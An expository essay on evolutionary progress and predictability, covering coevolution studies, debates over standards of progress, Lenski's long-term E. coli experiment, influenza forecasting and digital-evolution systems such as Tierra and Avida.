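To find out whether the equipment has improved, biologists can match organisms with opponents from other times. In an experiment reported in 2002, Angus Buckling and Paul Rainey let the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* coevolve for about 400 bacterial generations with a virus that infects it. The bacteria came to resist a wider range of viruses, and the viruses came to infect a wider range of bacteria, as Dawkins would expect. In longer experiments, however, the gains slowed and gave way to fluctuations. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues reported fluctuations in nature too, after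 reviving water fleas and their parasites from layers of mud in a Belgian pond. On average, the water fleas were more vulnerable to parasites of their own time than to earlier or later ones. Both sides had kept changing, but the later parasites were not generally better at infecting water fleas.

Evolution can also go in a circle. Sen points out that one type may beat a second, and the second a third, while the first cannot beat the third. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three such types. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated males, yellow-throated males sneak matings in orange males' territories, and blue males guard their mates closely enough to keep yellow males away. Each type becomes common in turn and is an improvement on the one it replaces, but after three replacements the population is back where it started.

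The physical environment changes as well. Desmond cites Gould's example of the woolly mammoth, which was better suited to a cold climate than a modern elephant is, but was not a better elephant in general. Vermeij argued that escalation between enemies has left modern species able to cope with a wider range of conditions than ancient ones could. Sen replies that a species that does well in harsher surroundings need not do better in milder ones. A thick shell, for instance, is mostly a burden where there are no shell-crushing predators.

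These objections leave Dawkins with a narrower claim, that a lineage can improve as long as its task stays the same. Some tasks stay the same for a long time. Light has always obeyed the same laws, so an eye that forms a sharp image today would have formed one 500 million years ago. But a defence against a particular parasite may be useless within a few years.

### Using what others leave unused

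Desmond agrees that progress in Dawkins's sense has no general basis in the theory of selection, because organisms are better adapted only relative to an environment, and environments change. He tries to base progress on these environmental changes instead. He first has to answer Gould's claim that a random walk away from a lower limit on complexity can explain the trend without selection. A thousand genes with two versions each can combine in about 10³⁰¹ ways, far too many for lineages to have found complex animals by sampling genotypes blindly. Selection must therefore have guided many of the steps. If so, Gould's model requires that environments favouring more complexity have been about as common as environments favouring less, which Desmond calls as speculative as assuming the opposite.

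He is right that a random walk should not win by default, but McShea's tests can at least check the assumption in particular groups.

Desmond starts from the fact that resources and conditions vary in time and space. An organism that can use a pattern of variation that its competitors ignore escapes some of the competition. Many birds migrate to places where, for a season, there is more food than the resident species can eat. Living things also keep creating new patterns of variation, as cross-feeding bacteria do. Desmond concludes that life as a whole will tend to exploit more and more of this variation, a trend he calls evolutionary unfolding.

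He measures an organism's place in the trend by how many patterns it can respond to adaptively. Squid and octopuses score higher than clams and mussels because they see sharp images and sense their surroundings in more ways. Many pairs can't be ranked. For example, a deep-sea anglerfish and a mole respond to such different things that neither need be ahead of the other.

The trend resembles Simpson's expansion of life, and it gives some support to the idea that open niches drive evolution in new directions. But it need not involve more kinds of parts, and it continues only if new openings keep appearing. Desmond thinks they can never run out, but in the experiments on diversity, resident species sometimes seemed to close openings, as *P. fluorescens* may have done to *E. coli*.

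The claim is also hard to test. The ancestors of plants lost the ability to move, but this gave grazing animals an opportunity, so Desmond does not count such losses against the trend. He suggests using body size or levels of nesting as a proxy, but would first need to show that either rises with the number of patterns an organism can exploit. Until someone shows this, his argument better supports a widening range of ways to live than a general improvement in organisms. He accepts that some animals succeed without exploiting more variation. Sloths do well by saving energy, and tardigrades, microscopic animals found in almost every habitat, survive bad conditions largely by shutting down.

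### Success by which standard?

The philosopher Elliott Sober defined progress as directional change plus values. Desmond disagrees, because one competitor can be better than another in a given environment whatever anyone thinks of it. That is true of a single contest, but to judge the whole history of life, we have to decide which contests matter. Humans rank near the top by number of cell types, but plants outweigh animals about 200 to one in total mass, and Antarctic krill outweigh all wild mammals at least ten times over.

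McShea sorts standards of success into six kinds, based on God, reason, nature, the individual, culture or human nature. He finds only two useful for studying evolution: what people in general approve of, and what the evolutionary process tends to promote. He calls the latter what nature "values", in quotation marks because nothing is actually doing the valuing. Even this standard has no single scale. He lists about 18 quantities that researchers have argued increase over the history of life, from intelligence to energy use, but gives no formula for weighing them against each other. Researchers have documented a trend across all of life for only three of them: body size, energy use relative to mass, and levels of nesting. Quantities can also move in opposite directions. The number of cell types increased among animals as a whole, while the number of skull bones fell within the vertebrates.

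McShea mainly warns against changing standards halfway through an argument. Someone may define complexity as levels of nesting, show that it has risen, and then claim that humans have reached a new level because they have language. Language may be a great achievement, but it does not add a level of nesting. The biologist E. O. Wilson made a similar shift in 1992, when he wrote that animals had evolved "upward" in body size, feeding techniques and social organisation. A change in body size is an increase, while a change in feeding techniques is an improvement, and the word "upward" also suggests approval.

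What evolution promotes can conflict with what people value. A species that wipes out its competitors and strips its surroundings may be a success by the evolutionary standard but a disaster by the human one. McShea thinks that no third standard could settle the matter, and that success by one standard isn't evidence of success by the other.

Sen imagines that tyrants keep a human-like species in inhuman conditions, and that it evolves into excellent slaves who survive stubbornly and reproduce very fast. Their fitness has risen, but few people would call this progress. Sen proposes judging progress by the lives that creatures can lead. He also considers the objection that our values, as products of selection, must favour whatever it produces. But we dislike pain even though it helps us survive, and we can enjoy a Cézanne with colour vision that probably helped our ancestors find food.

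Ignoring this distinction has had practical consequences. Around 1900, supporters of eugenics took the survival of the fittest as a guide to what people ought to want, and some called for forced sterilisation. The theory of natural selection explains why some variants leave more descendants, but it gives no reason to help them do so.

### The parasite in the salmon

*Henneguya salminicola*, the salmon parasite that has almost certainly lost the ability to breathe oxygen, is a good test of whether later or more complex organisms are better. It evolved later than its free-living ancestors but has far fewer kinds of parts, so the two criteria give opposite answers about whether it is better than they were.

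A jellyfish hunts in the open sea, and the parasite lives in the muscle of a salmon. Neither could survive in the other's habitat, so which is better depends on where they live. Losing a gut and nerves has not stopped the parasite's relatives from spreading, since biologists have described more than 2,000 species of myxozoans. Some of the losses may be due to genetic drift, so we cannot assume that each one helped.

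The parasite is also a problem for Dawkins's definition, which requires a lineage to improve its fit by adding features that work together. If a lineage improves its fit by discarding such features, we can keep the definition and say that the parasite has not progressed, although it suits its way of life better than its ancestors would. Or we can count any improvement in fit as progress, but then progress no longer implies that anything accumulates. The parasite's lineage extended the range of places where animals live, but by Desmond's measure the parasite has probably gone backwards, since it has no nerves with which to detect most changes around it.

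The parasite's success is no reason to call the change good, either. Its cysts can make salmon flesh unfit for sale, and a fishing crew would be glad to see it die out, however simple or complex it was.

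## How far can the course of evolution be predicted?

Whether we can predict evolution depends partly on how much detail we ask for. A biologist who studied the free-living ancestors of the salmon parasite might have guessed that some of their descendants would become parasites, since many kinds of animals have, but nobody would have guessed that one would live in salmon muscle and have no mitochondrial DNA.

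### Replaying life's tape

Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989) is about the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed roughly 508 million years old. In it, he imagined rewinding the history of life to the time of those fossils, erasing everything that followed and letting it run again. If the second history resembled the first, the first was more or less inevitable. But Gould expected that any replay "would lead evolution down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*).

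His reason was contingency, the dependence of an outcome on chance events earlier in history. One of the Burgess animals was *Pikaia*, a swimming creature a few centimetres long that Gould considered close to the ancestry of vertebrates. He saw nothing in the fossils to suggest that it would succeed. As *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution* explains, he thought that the survivors might have survived because of accidents such as environmental catastrophes, not because their bodies were better or more complex. If *Pikaia* and its relatives had died out, there might have been no fish, dinosaurs or people.

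Simon Conway Morris, a British palaeontologist who had studied the same fossils, came to the opposite conclusion. His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to similar problems. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. In *Evolution* (2010) he adds that bacteria and archaea, two groups of single-celled organisms that separated very early, each evolved a rotating motor that drives a flagellum. Members of both groups have also adapted in similar ways to very hot or very salty water. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* summarises his argument that life has a finite set of niches, whose problems have a finite number of solutions, so lineages keep arriving at the same ones.

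Both men can be right if one is describing outcomes in more detail than the other. Pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved powered flight, which suggests that a replay would probably produce flying vertebrates of some kind. The structure of their wings would be harder to predict, because it differed in each group. A pterosaur's wing was supported mainly by one very long finger, a bat's stretches across several fingers, and a bird's consists largely of feathers.

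Gould doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, whereas Conway Morris argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that something like us was almost bound to appear. Intelligence like ours has evolved only once, so a list of convergences cannot settle the disagreement. Such lists are also weak evidence more generally, because biologists notice when two lineages solve a problem in the same way but rarely count the lineages that solved it differently or not at all. For example, before people arrived, New Zealand had no land mammals except bats, and its largest plant-eaters were moa, birds that filled a role deer fill elsewhere.

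A detailed prediction about evolution can sometimes be as good as a more general one. *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems* reports that sticklebacks, small fish with armoured sides, often lose their armour through changes in the same genes when they move from the sea into streams with few predators. In *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, Orgogozo (2015) surveyed known cases in animals, plants and yeasts, and found that different species have often evolved similar traits through separate mutations in the same genes. She concludes that evolution can be partly predictable at higher levels even though individual mutations arise unpredictably. Sticklebacks are weaker evidence for this than they seem, however, because many populations inherited the same gene variant from the sea instead of each evolving its own.

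Chance can have lasting effects because the usefulness of one mutation may depend on another. Suppose mutation A has no effect by itself, and mutation B speeds up growth by 5% in cells with A but slows it by 5% in cells without A. Whether B spreads then depends on whether A has already become common by luck. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* points out that later changes would not depend on earlier ones if mutations never affected each other's usefulness.

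### Twelve flasks of bacteria

Nobody can rerun the Cambrian period, but in 1988 the American biologist Richard Lenski set up twelve populations of *E. coli* to evolve in parallel. All twelve came from the same ancestor, except that six carried a marker mutation that did not affect their fitness. *Daily Transfers, Archiving Populations, and Measuring Fitness in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment* (Barrick, Blount and colleagues, 2023) describes how a researcher moves 1% of each population every day to a flask of fresh broth containing a small amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 doublings, until the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples of the bacteria, which can be thawed and grown decades later.

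The researchers measure fitness by thawing the ancestor and growing it in the same flask as its descendants. Fitness here means the growth rate of the evolved bacteria divided by the ancestor's, so bacteria with a fitness of 1.5 double 15 times while the ancestor doubles 10 times.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give the formulas, where w is average fitness and t is the number of generations:

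- **Hyperbolic curve:** w = 1 + 0.7007 × t ÷ (t + 4,431)
- **Power law:** w = (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950

Both curves rise more and more slowly, but only the hyperbolic curve has an upper limit, at a fitness of about 1.70. Under the power law, fitness rises by 46% in the first 10,000 generations and by only 1.7% between generations 50,000 and 60,000. Fitness would take about 286,000 generations, or nearly 120 years of daily transfers, to reach twice the ancestor's level.

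The power law fitted the data better than the hyperbolic curve. When Wiser's team fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbolic curve predicted too little improvement. Lenski and 21 colleagues then ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations. The table compares the gains they measured with those the two curves predicted.

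| Generations | Hyperbolic curve | Power law | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the second row is strictly a forecast, because Wiser's team fitted the curves to data up to generation 50,000. In that row, the measured gain is far above the hyperbolic prediction, and its difference from the power-law prediction could be due to chance. Over the whole period, the bacteria did slightly better than the power law predicted.

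Fitness has not levelled off as it did in the earlier example with three variants, because new mutations keep arising. Two effects slow the gains. Bacteria with different useful mutations compete, so many good mutations are lost to better ones. A useful mutation also tends to help less in a cell that is already fit. Wiser's team built a model from these two effects, and it produces a power law. The model also predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster, which they did.

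A forecast of average fitness does not identify the fittest population. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, recalculated fitness per daily cycle instead of per generation. Both measures gave the same long-term trend, but they gave different rankings of the populations at almost every time point and different results for which was the fittest.

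The populations have also changed in similar ways. According to Michigan State University's *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU* (2025), their cells became larger, and the populations now start growing as soon as they reach fresh broth, whereas the ancestor took about an hour. Mutations often occur in the same genes in different populations, though researchers can't usually predict the exact mutations or their order. *Parallel but distinct adaptive routes in the budding and fission yeasts* reports the same combination of predictable fitness gains and unpredictable mutations in yeast.

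In 2017, Benjamin Good and colleagues sequenced samples spanning 60,000 generations of Lenski's experiment and found that two or more lineages had coexisted for long periods in nine of the twelve populations. Lenski had expected each useful mutation to drive out its competitors. Rainey and Travisano's *P. fluorescens* did not diversify within days in shaken containers, but over thousands of generations, even a shaken flask with one main food can come to support several types. In one well-studied population, one type lives partly on the other's waste.

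### The flask that turned cloudy

The broth also contains citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally can't eat citrate when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, one flask became cloudier than the others because some of its bacteria had begun to eat citrate and had multiplied. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) reported in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that still only one of the twelve populations had evolved the ability to eat citrate in the presence of oxygen.

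Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, investigated why citrate use evolved so rarely. It might have required a single, extremely unlikely mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations in the population where it evolved. To find out, Zachary Blount thawed bacteria from many points in that population's history and let them evolve again. If only a rare mutation was needed, the original ancestor should have produced citrate users as often as its later descendants did. In three separate sets of replays, citrate users evolved much more often from later samples, as National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* recounts. Earlier mutations had therefore made citrate use more likely, but even the later samples usually produced no citrate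 users.

In 2012 Blount and colleagues traced the ability to use citrate to a duplicated stretch of DNA. The duplication placed a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell beside a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015), identified one of the earlier mutations that had helped citrate use evolve. It made an enzyme called citrate synthase more active, and selection favoured it because this helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a different food. The mutation later helped the first, inefficient citrate users avoid extinction. Once other mutations had improved citrate use, it became harmful, and new mutations reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level.

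Critics dispute how much the case reveals about contingency. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 independent citrate users in as few as 12 to 100 generations. Taylor, in *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, describes the resulting dispute as more about semantics than science. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025), add that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think that with another common laboratory strain, citrate users would probably have evolved quickly in all twelve flasks.

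These results show that the necessary mutations are not extraordinarily rare when selection strongly favours them. But they don't account for Blount's replays, in which earlier and later bacteria had different chances of evolving citrate use under the same conditions. And if the ancestor's broken gene caused the long delay, the delay was itself an effect of history. Citrate use seems to be predictable when selection directly favours it, but not in Lenski's flasks.

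Later events were no easier to predict. The citrate users released other substances that bacteria can eat, chiefly succinate, fumarate and malate. Caroline Turner and colleagues reported in 2023 that the flask had gone from one limiting food to at least five. Bacteria that could not use citrate lived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations, partly by eating these substances, and then died out.

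In 2015 Turner, Blount and Lenski tested whether a better citrate user had made that extinction inevitable. They ran 20 replays from each of two frozen samples of the population, one taken within 500 generations of the extinction and one several thousand generations earlier. The non-users survived in all 40. They could even reinvade the population when reintroduced after their extinction. The researchers concluded that a rare, unnoticed disturbance in the flask had probably wiped them out.

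In *Return of the coli* (2025), Barrick reports that the experiment restarted at Michigan State University in September 2025, at 82,000 generations, after three years in Texas, and that his team froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. Half the populations began with a marker mutation that makes their colonies white instead of red on a test plate. Before the restart, Alexa Morton, then the laboratory's manager, found a single red colony among about a hundred from one of these populations at generation 80,000. By generation 80,767 all 54 colonies were red. Sequencing of an earlier red colony showed that a new mutation had exactly reversed the marker mutation. This reversal should not affect fitness in the flasks, so it probably spread because the same cells carried some other, useful mutation. Nobody had seen such a reversal in more than 30 years of the experiment, or could have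 predicted which population it would occur in.

In a 2018 review of such experiments and of comparisons between wild species, Blount, Lenski and Jonathan Losos found that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but that outcomes differ more as lineages accumulate separate histories. Over short stretches of evolution, this supports Conway Morris's view that outcomes are repeatable, but over long ones it supports Gould's view that they depend on chance events in a lineage's history.

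### Forecasting next year's influenza

Public health already relies on short-term forecasts of evolution. Influenza viruses keep changing the surface proteins that our immune systems recognise, and a vaccine takes many months to make. Experts therefore have to choose the strains for each season's vaccine before they know which variants will dominate.

Richard Neher, Colin Russell and Boris Shraiman showed in *Predicting evolution from the shape of genealogical trees* (2014) that a virus's family tree can help predict its evolution. A fit virus leaves many descendants, so a part of the tree that has branched a lot recently probably contains fit viruses. They estimated fitness from the branching alone and picked the virus most likely to be close to the ancestor of next season's viruses. When tested on past seasons of A/H3N2, a common type of influenza, the method gave useful information in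 16 of 19 years, and its choice was close to the best possible in about 30% of cases.

The method assumes that viruses differ in fitness because of many mutations with small effects. If a rare mutation with a large effect determines which virus succeeds, the earlier shape of the tree can't be used to predict the outcome, because such a mutation can make almost any virus the fittest in one generation.

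A later study, *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), gives reason to doubt that the forecasts succeed by identifying the fittest viruses. It tracked individual mutations and found that the best predictor of whether one would take over was how common it already was. A mutation found in 30% of viruses had roughly a 30% chance of taking over, even if it had recently been spreading, which is about what we would expect if it had no advantage. Tree-based methods could still choose good representatives of future viruses, partly because they tend to pick typical ones.

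Long lead times and delays in data also limit accuracy. Huddleston and Bedford (2025), in *Timely vaccine strain selection and genomic surveillance improve evolutionary forecast accuracy*, note that forecasters have to look about 12 months ahead, using sequences that become public about three months after doctors collect the samples. Better models can still help. Rodríguez-Horta and Barton (2026), in *Sequence-structured fitness landscapes predict influenza evolution*, used a model that combined information from related variants. It was better at predicting which mutations would spread or disappear than models that ignored selection or projected current growth.

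### Could anyone list new niches in advance?

Influenza forecasters choose among variants that already exist, but to forecast a new way of living, we would first need a list of the possibilities. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for everything one step away from what now exists, and each step changes what the next steps could be.

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that evolution cannot have laws of motion like those of physics. To predict the swing of a pendulum, a physicist specifies all the positions and speeds it could have, then applies a law that leads from one state to the next. In evolution, they argue, nobody can specify the possible states beforehand, because organisms keep creating new niches and so new kinds of selection. For example, once fish had swim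 bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live inside one. The bladder made such a worm possible without causing it to evolve, which they call enablement. Kauffman restated the argument in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), but also proposed that the biosphere might obey more abstract laws.

The argument is persuasive for forests and oceans but weaker for laboratory flasks. Lenski's team knew that their flasks contained citrate and that *E. coli* wasn't eating it, so they could have listed it as a possible niche in 1988. A good chemist might also have listed the by-products the bacteria would leave behind. And our failure to list every niche in the biosphere does not prove that no complete list could exist.

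The rate at which new things appear may follow a statistical law even if no one can list the possibilities. Insurers can estimate how many customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. Similarly, Wiser's power law predicts how much fitness will rise without identifying future mutations.

Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto and colleagues applied this idea to the adjacent possible itself in 2014. Imagine an urn of coloured balls. We draw one at random and return it with ρ more of the same colour. If that colour has never come up before, we also add ν + 1 balls in colours that are new to the urn, so each novelty makes others possible. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after n draws grows roughly as

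n^(ν/ρ)

If ν is 1 and ρ is 2, four times as many draws give about twice as many colours. The model predicts how quickly new colours accumulate, but not which colour will appear next. The team found similar patterns in the words in books, edits to Wikipedia and the songs people listen to.

That is a good reply to the claim that unpredictable forms rule out any law, but the evidence comes from human culture, and the urn's rules never change. In evolution, a new niche can alter the conditions that a statistical law depends on. Lenski and colleagues had to leave the citrate users out of their test of the power law because the standard method for measuring fitness does not work for bacteria that can eat the citrate in the broth, so their forecast held for populations that had stayed in the old niche.

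The table sets out how far prediction has succeeded for different questions.

| Question | How predictable? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which way will a population change under known selection? | Usually predictable | All nine *E. coli* populations tested kept gaining fitness |
| How fast will it change? | Often predictable while conditions stay the same | The power law was about one percentage point too low over 10,000 generations |
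| Will separate lineages find similar solutions? | Often, especially if they are close relatives | Sticklebacks lose armour in streams with few predators |
| Which existing variant will do best next year? | Partly predictable | Influenza forecasts were useful in 16 of 19 years |
| Which niche will open? | Rarely predictable outside simple environments | Fish with swim bladders provided a new home for other organisms |
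| Which lineage will take it, and when? | Mostly unpredictable | One *E. coli* population in twelve began to eat citrate, after about 31,000 generations |
| What will happen afterwards? | Mostly unpredictable | The bacteria that could not eat citrate died out, but survived in all 40 replays |

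## What has evolved in computer worlds?

A bacterium that could eat citrate took about 15 years to evolve in Lenski's flasks. In a computer, researchers can start hundreds of populations from one ancestor, record every mutation and follow thousands of generations much faster. They also build the world the populations live in, so any result about niches or complexity depends partly on what they put in it.

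### A program that copies itself

A digital organism is a short computer program that copies itself. Each of its instructions tells a processor to do something simple, such as add two numbers or jump to another place in the program. Some of them copy the whole program, one instruction at a time, into free memory, where the copy runs as a separate program. Copying occasionally goes wrong, and offspring inherit the errors. Memory and processor time are limited, so programs that copy themselves in fewer steps, or get more time to run, tend to leave more descendants. All three of Lewontin's conditions hold, so the programs undergo natural selection rather than just model it.

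*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) contrasts worlds where programs copy themselves with a method closer to animal breeding, in which the researcher writes a fitness function, a rule that scores variants and determines which ones the computer copies. An engineer who wants a walking robot might score each design by how far it gets before it falls, then breed from the best. In a world without a fitness function, nobody chooses which programs are copied, but the designer's rules still make some better at copying themselves than others.

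### Tierra

The ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra to see what would evolve from a program that could only copy itself. Ray explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991) that almost any mutation in ordinary machine code produces a program that doesn't work, so he simulated a computer whose language has only 32 instructions. Programs in this language find a place in memory by searching for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address, much as one molecule binds to another with a complementary shape.

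Ray put a single program, 80 instructions long, into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program located the patterns that marked its beginning and end, subtracted one position from the other to find its length, reserved a block of memory of that length and copied itself there. This took 839 steps the first time and 813 each time after that. The programs took turns running, each for a short time. Once the memory was 80% full, the system began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deleted programs that made errors sooner. The memory reached that point after about 400,000 steps, when it held about 375 programs.

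Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. A change to one bit of the ancestor could make the pattern in front of its copying instructions identical to the pattern that marked its end. A program with this mutation calculated its length as 45 and copied only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring had no copying instructions and could not reproduce on their own. But Ray's rules stopped programs only from overwriting their neighbours, not from running their neighbours' code. A 45-instruction program could therefore use the copying instructions of a complete program nearby, and it took less time to copy than its host did.

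Like the parasitic RNAs in Mizuuchi's droplets, these parasites could not completely replace their hosts. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a host to reproduce, and their failed searches caused them to be deleted sooner. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle began again.

Some hosts, 79 instructions long, evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it multiplied a little and then died out. In some runs, a 51-instruction parasite later evolved that could persist among the resistant hosts.

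Other hosts exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran such a host's copying instructions, the host kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its position and length with the host's own. The parasite's processor time then went into copying the host. Ray called these hosts hyper-parasites, and they drove the ordinary parasites extinct.

The survivors were close relatives. Among them, Ray found 61-instruction programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. This cooperation allowed them to be 24% shorter than the ancestor, but it also left them open to cheats. A 27-instruction program could sit between two cooperators and capture control as it passed from one to the other.

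Ray had written the ancestor, the language and the rules for running and deleting programs, but none of these ways of living. The memory was as uniform as a shaken flask. The programs created the new niches, as gall wasps do when they provide a home for other wasps. Parasites could also keep niches open. With mutation switched off, Ray started a community with 20 sizes of host, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million steps. When he added the 45-instruction parasite and ran the community slightly longer, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's own. Still, parasitism was possible only because Ray had let programs run each other's code.

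### Why the programs shrank

Programs in Tierra often became shorter. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Spiegelman's RNA had shrunk similarly when it only had to be copied.

In Tierra, the tendency to shrink depended on how Ray shared out processor time. He set each program's turn in proportion to

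Lᵖ

where L is the program's length and p is a number he chose. If p is 0, all programs get equal turns, so one that is half as long as another can reproduce about twice as often. If p is 1, the longer program gets twice as much time, which cancels the disadvantage. If p is 2, it gets four times as much and reproduces about twice as often as the shorter one.

Ray's longest runs used a p of 1. Programs stayed close to 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then jumped to about 400 to 800. When the rule favoured long programs, they usually levelled off in the upper hundreds, though in one run they passed 23,000. Selection for speed therefore shortens programs only in worlds where shorter programs are faster. The longer programs weren't necessarily more complex, since they were built from the same 32 kinds of instruction.

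Longer programs were also more likely to be copied with errors. Copying introduced about one error in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so between 3% and 8% of the ancestor's copies contained an error. For a program of 1,000 instructions, about a third to two thirds of copies would contain one, before counting other mutations. Two of Ray's communities died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because hardly any programs could still copy themselves accurately.

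### Avida and the value of simpler steps

In Avida, a system that Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and colleagues developed in the 1990s, programs copy themselves and can earn extra processor time by doing calculations. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) to investigate how evolution could produce a function that needs many instructions to work together.

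The hardest rewarded function, EQU, compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits agree. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives a 0 where both digits are 1 and a 1 everywhere else. A program needs at least five NAND operations to perform EQU. The table shows one way to compute EQU, starting from A = 1100 and B = 1010.

| Step | Operation | Result | Function performed so far |
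|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND B | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | A NAND step 1 | 1011 | B or not A |
| 3 | B NAND step 1 | 1101 | A or not B |
| 4 | Step 2 NAND step 3 | 0110 | XOR: 1 where the digits differ |
| 5 | Step 4 NAND step 4 | 1001 | EQU: 1 where the digits agree |

The intermediate results are among the simpler functions that could earn processor time, so a lineage could benefit at each stage, as an animal benefits from a patch of light-sensitive cells before it has a lens.

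*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) summarises experiments that rewarded populations with processor time for performing the function EQU and eight simpler functions, with more time for harder functions. Of 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU, but no population did when only EQU was rewarded.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* reports that no particular simpler function was essential for programs to evolve a complex one. The first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations. Some of those were harmful when they occurred, so a lineage can occasionally reach a complex function through a harmful mutation.

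The experiment is convincing evidence that mutation and selection can build a function with many interdependent parts if simpler functions are useful too. It doesn't show how often that condition holds in nature. The designers chose which calculations to reward and gave larger rewards for harder ones, so they built in selection for complexity, but the ways of performing the calculations evolved.

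### Digital parasites that favour harder functions

Zaman and colleagues removed the higher rewards for harder functions. A host program had to perform only one of the nine functions to obtain resources, and all the populations started with NOT, one of the two easiest. In half of the populations, they added parasites. A parasite could infect a host if it performed at least one of the host's functions, and an infection took 80% of the host's processor time.

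The logic function EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Zaman and colleagues measured a host's complexity as the smallest number of NAND operations needed for its hardest function. Complexity rose slightly even without parasites, which they compare to Gould's drunkard. The first hosts were at the lower limit, because a program that performed no function could not reproduce, so complexity could at first only increase.

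Parasites added a bias towards complexity. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the local parasites did not perform. Individual parasites often kept four or five functions, so a host could not escape by returning to one it had abandoned. Hosts instead moved on to untried functions, most of which were harder, although a typical host still performed only one at a time. If parasites had lost their old functions whenever they gained new ones, hosts could have alternated for ever between two easy functions.

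The researchers tested this explanation by keeping only one mutant host or parasite at each stage, which removed most of the advantage of attacking older kinds of host. Host complexity then rose no further than in populations without parasites. When they exposed hosts to a fixed set of parasites, or replayed the parasite changes from an earlier run, complexity rose more than without parasites but less than when hosts and parasites could respond to each other.

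This is some of the clearest evidence that coevolution can turn a passive trend into a driven one. It may not readily apply to animals, because the bias depends on a set of nine functions, nearly all of them harder than the one the hosts started with. A snail that needs a new defence against crabs may evolve a simpler one that works. The parasites were also part of the design. *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* explains that free-living programs in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, or parasites into free-living programs, whereas Ray's parasites descended from their hosts.

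### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra and Avida began with a self-copying program that a person had written. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with random code. Its usual set-up had 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. In the main language, BFF, only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions.

In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, then separated the halves and put them back. Because instructions and data shared the same memory, a running program could rewrite itself or its partner. There was no fitness function. An instruction could copy one byte, but none could copy a whole program.

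In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 rounds. Such a program contains a loop that copies one byte at a time until it has overwritten its partner. One of them wrote its bytes in reverse order but still produced an exact copy, because it read the same in both directions. Compressing the whole population into a file revealed the takeovers, because thousands of copies of one program compress far better than random bytes, which hardly compress.

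How readily self-copying programs arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. They also arose in the machine code of the Z80, a real computer chip. None arose in SUBLEQ, which has only one kind of instruction, even after billions of program runs. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. When they put one in by hand, it often took over, so the difficulty seems to be getting the first one.

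*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) mentions that Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) draws a close parallel with Barricelli's much older "numerical organisms", in which copying also arose from simple local rules. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copying programs arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and each other, rather than from lucky starting strings or mutations. In their experiments, self-copying programs took over within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, but did so in about half of the longer runs even with mutation switched off and the sequence of pairings fixed.

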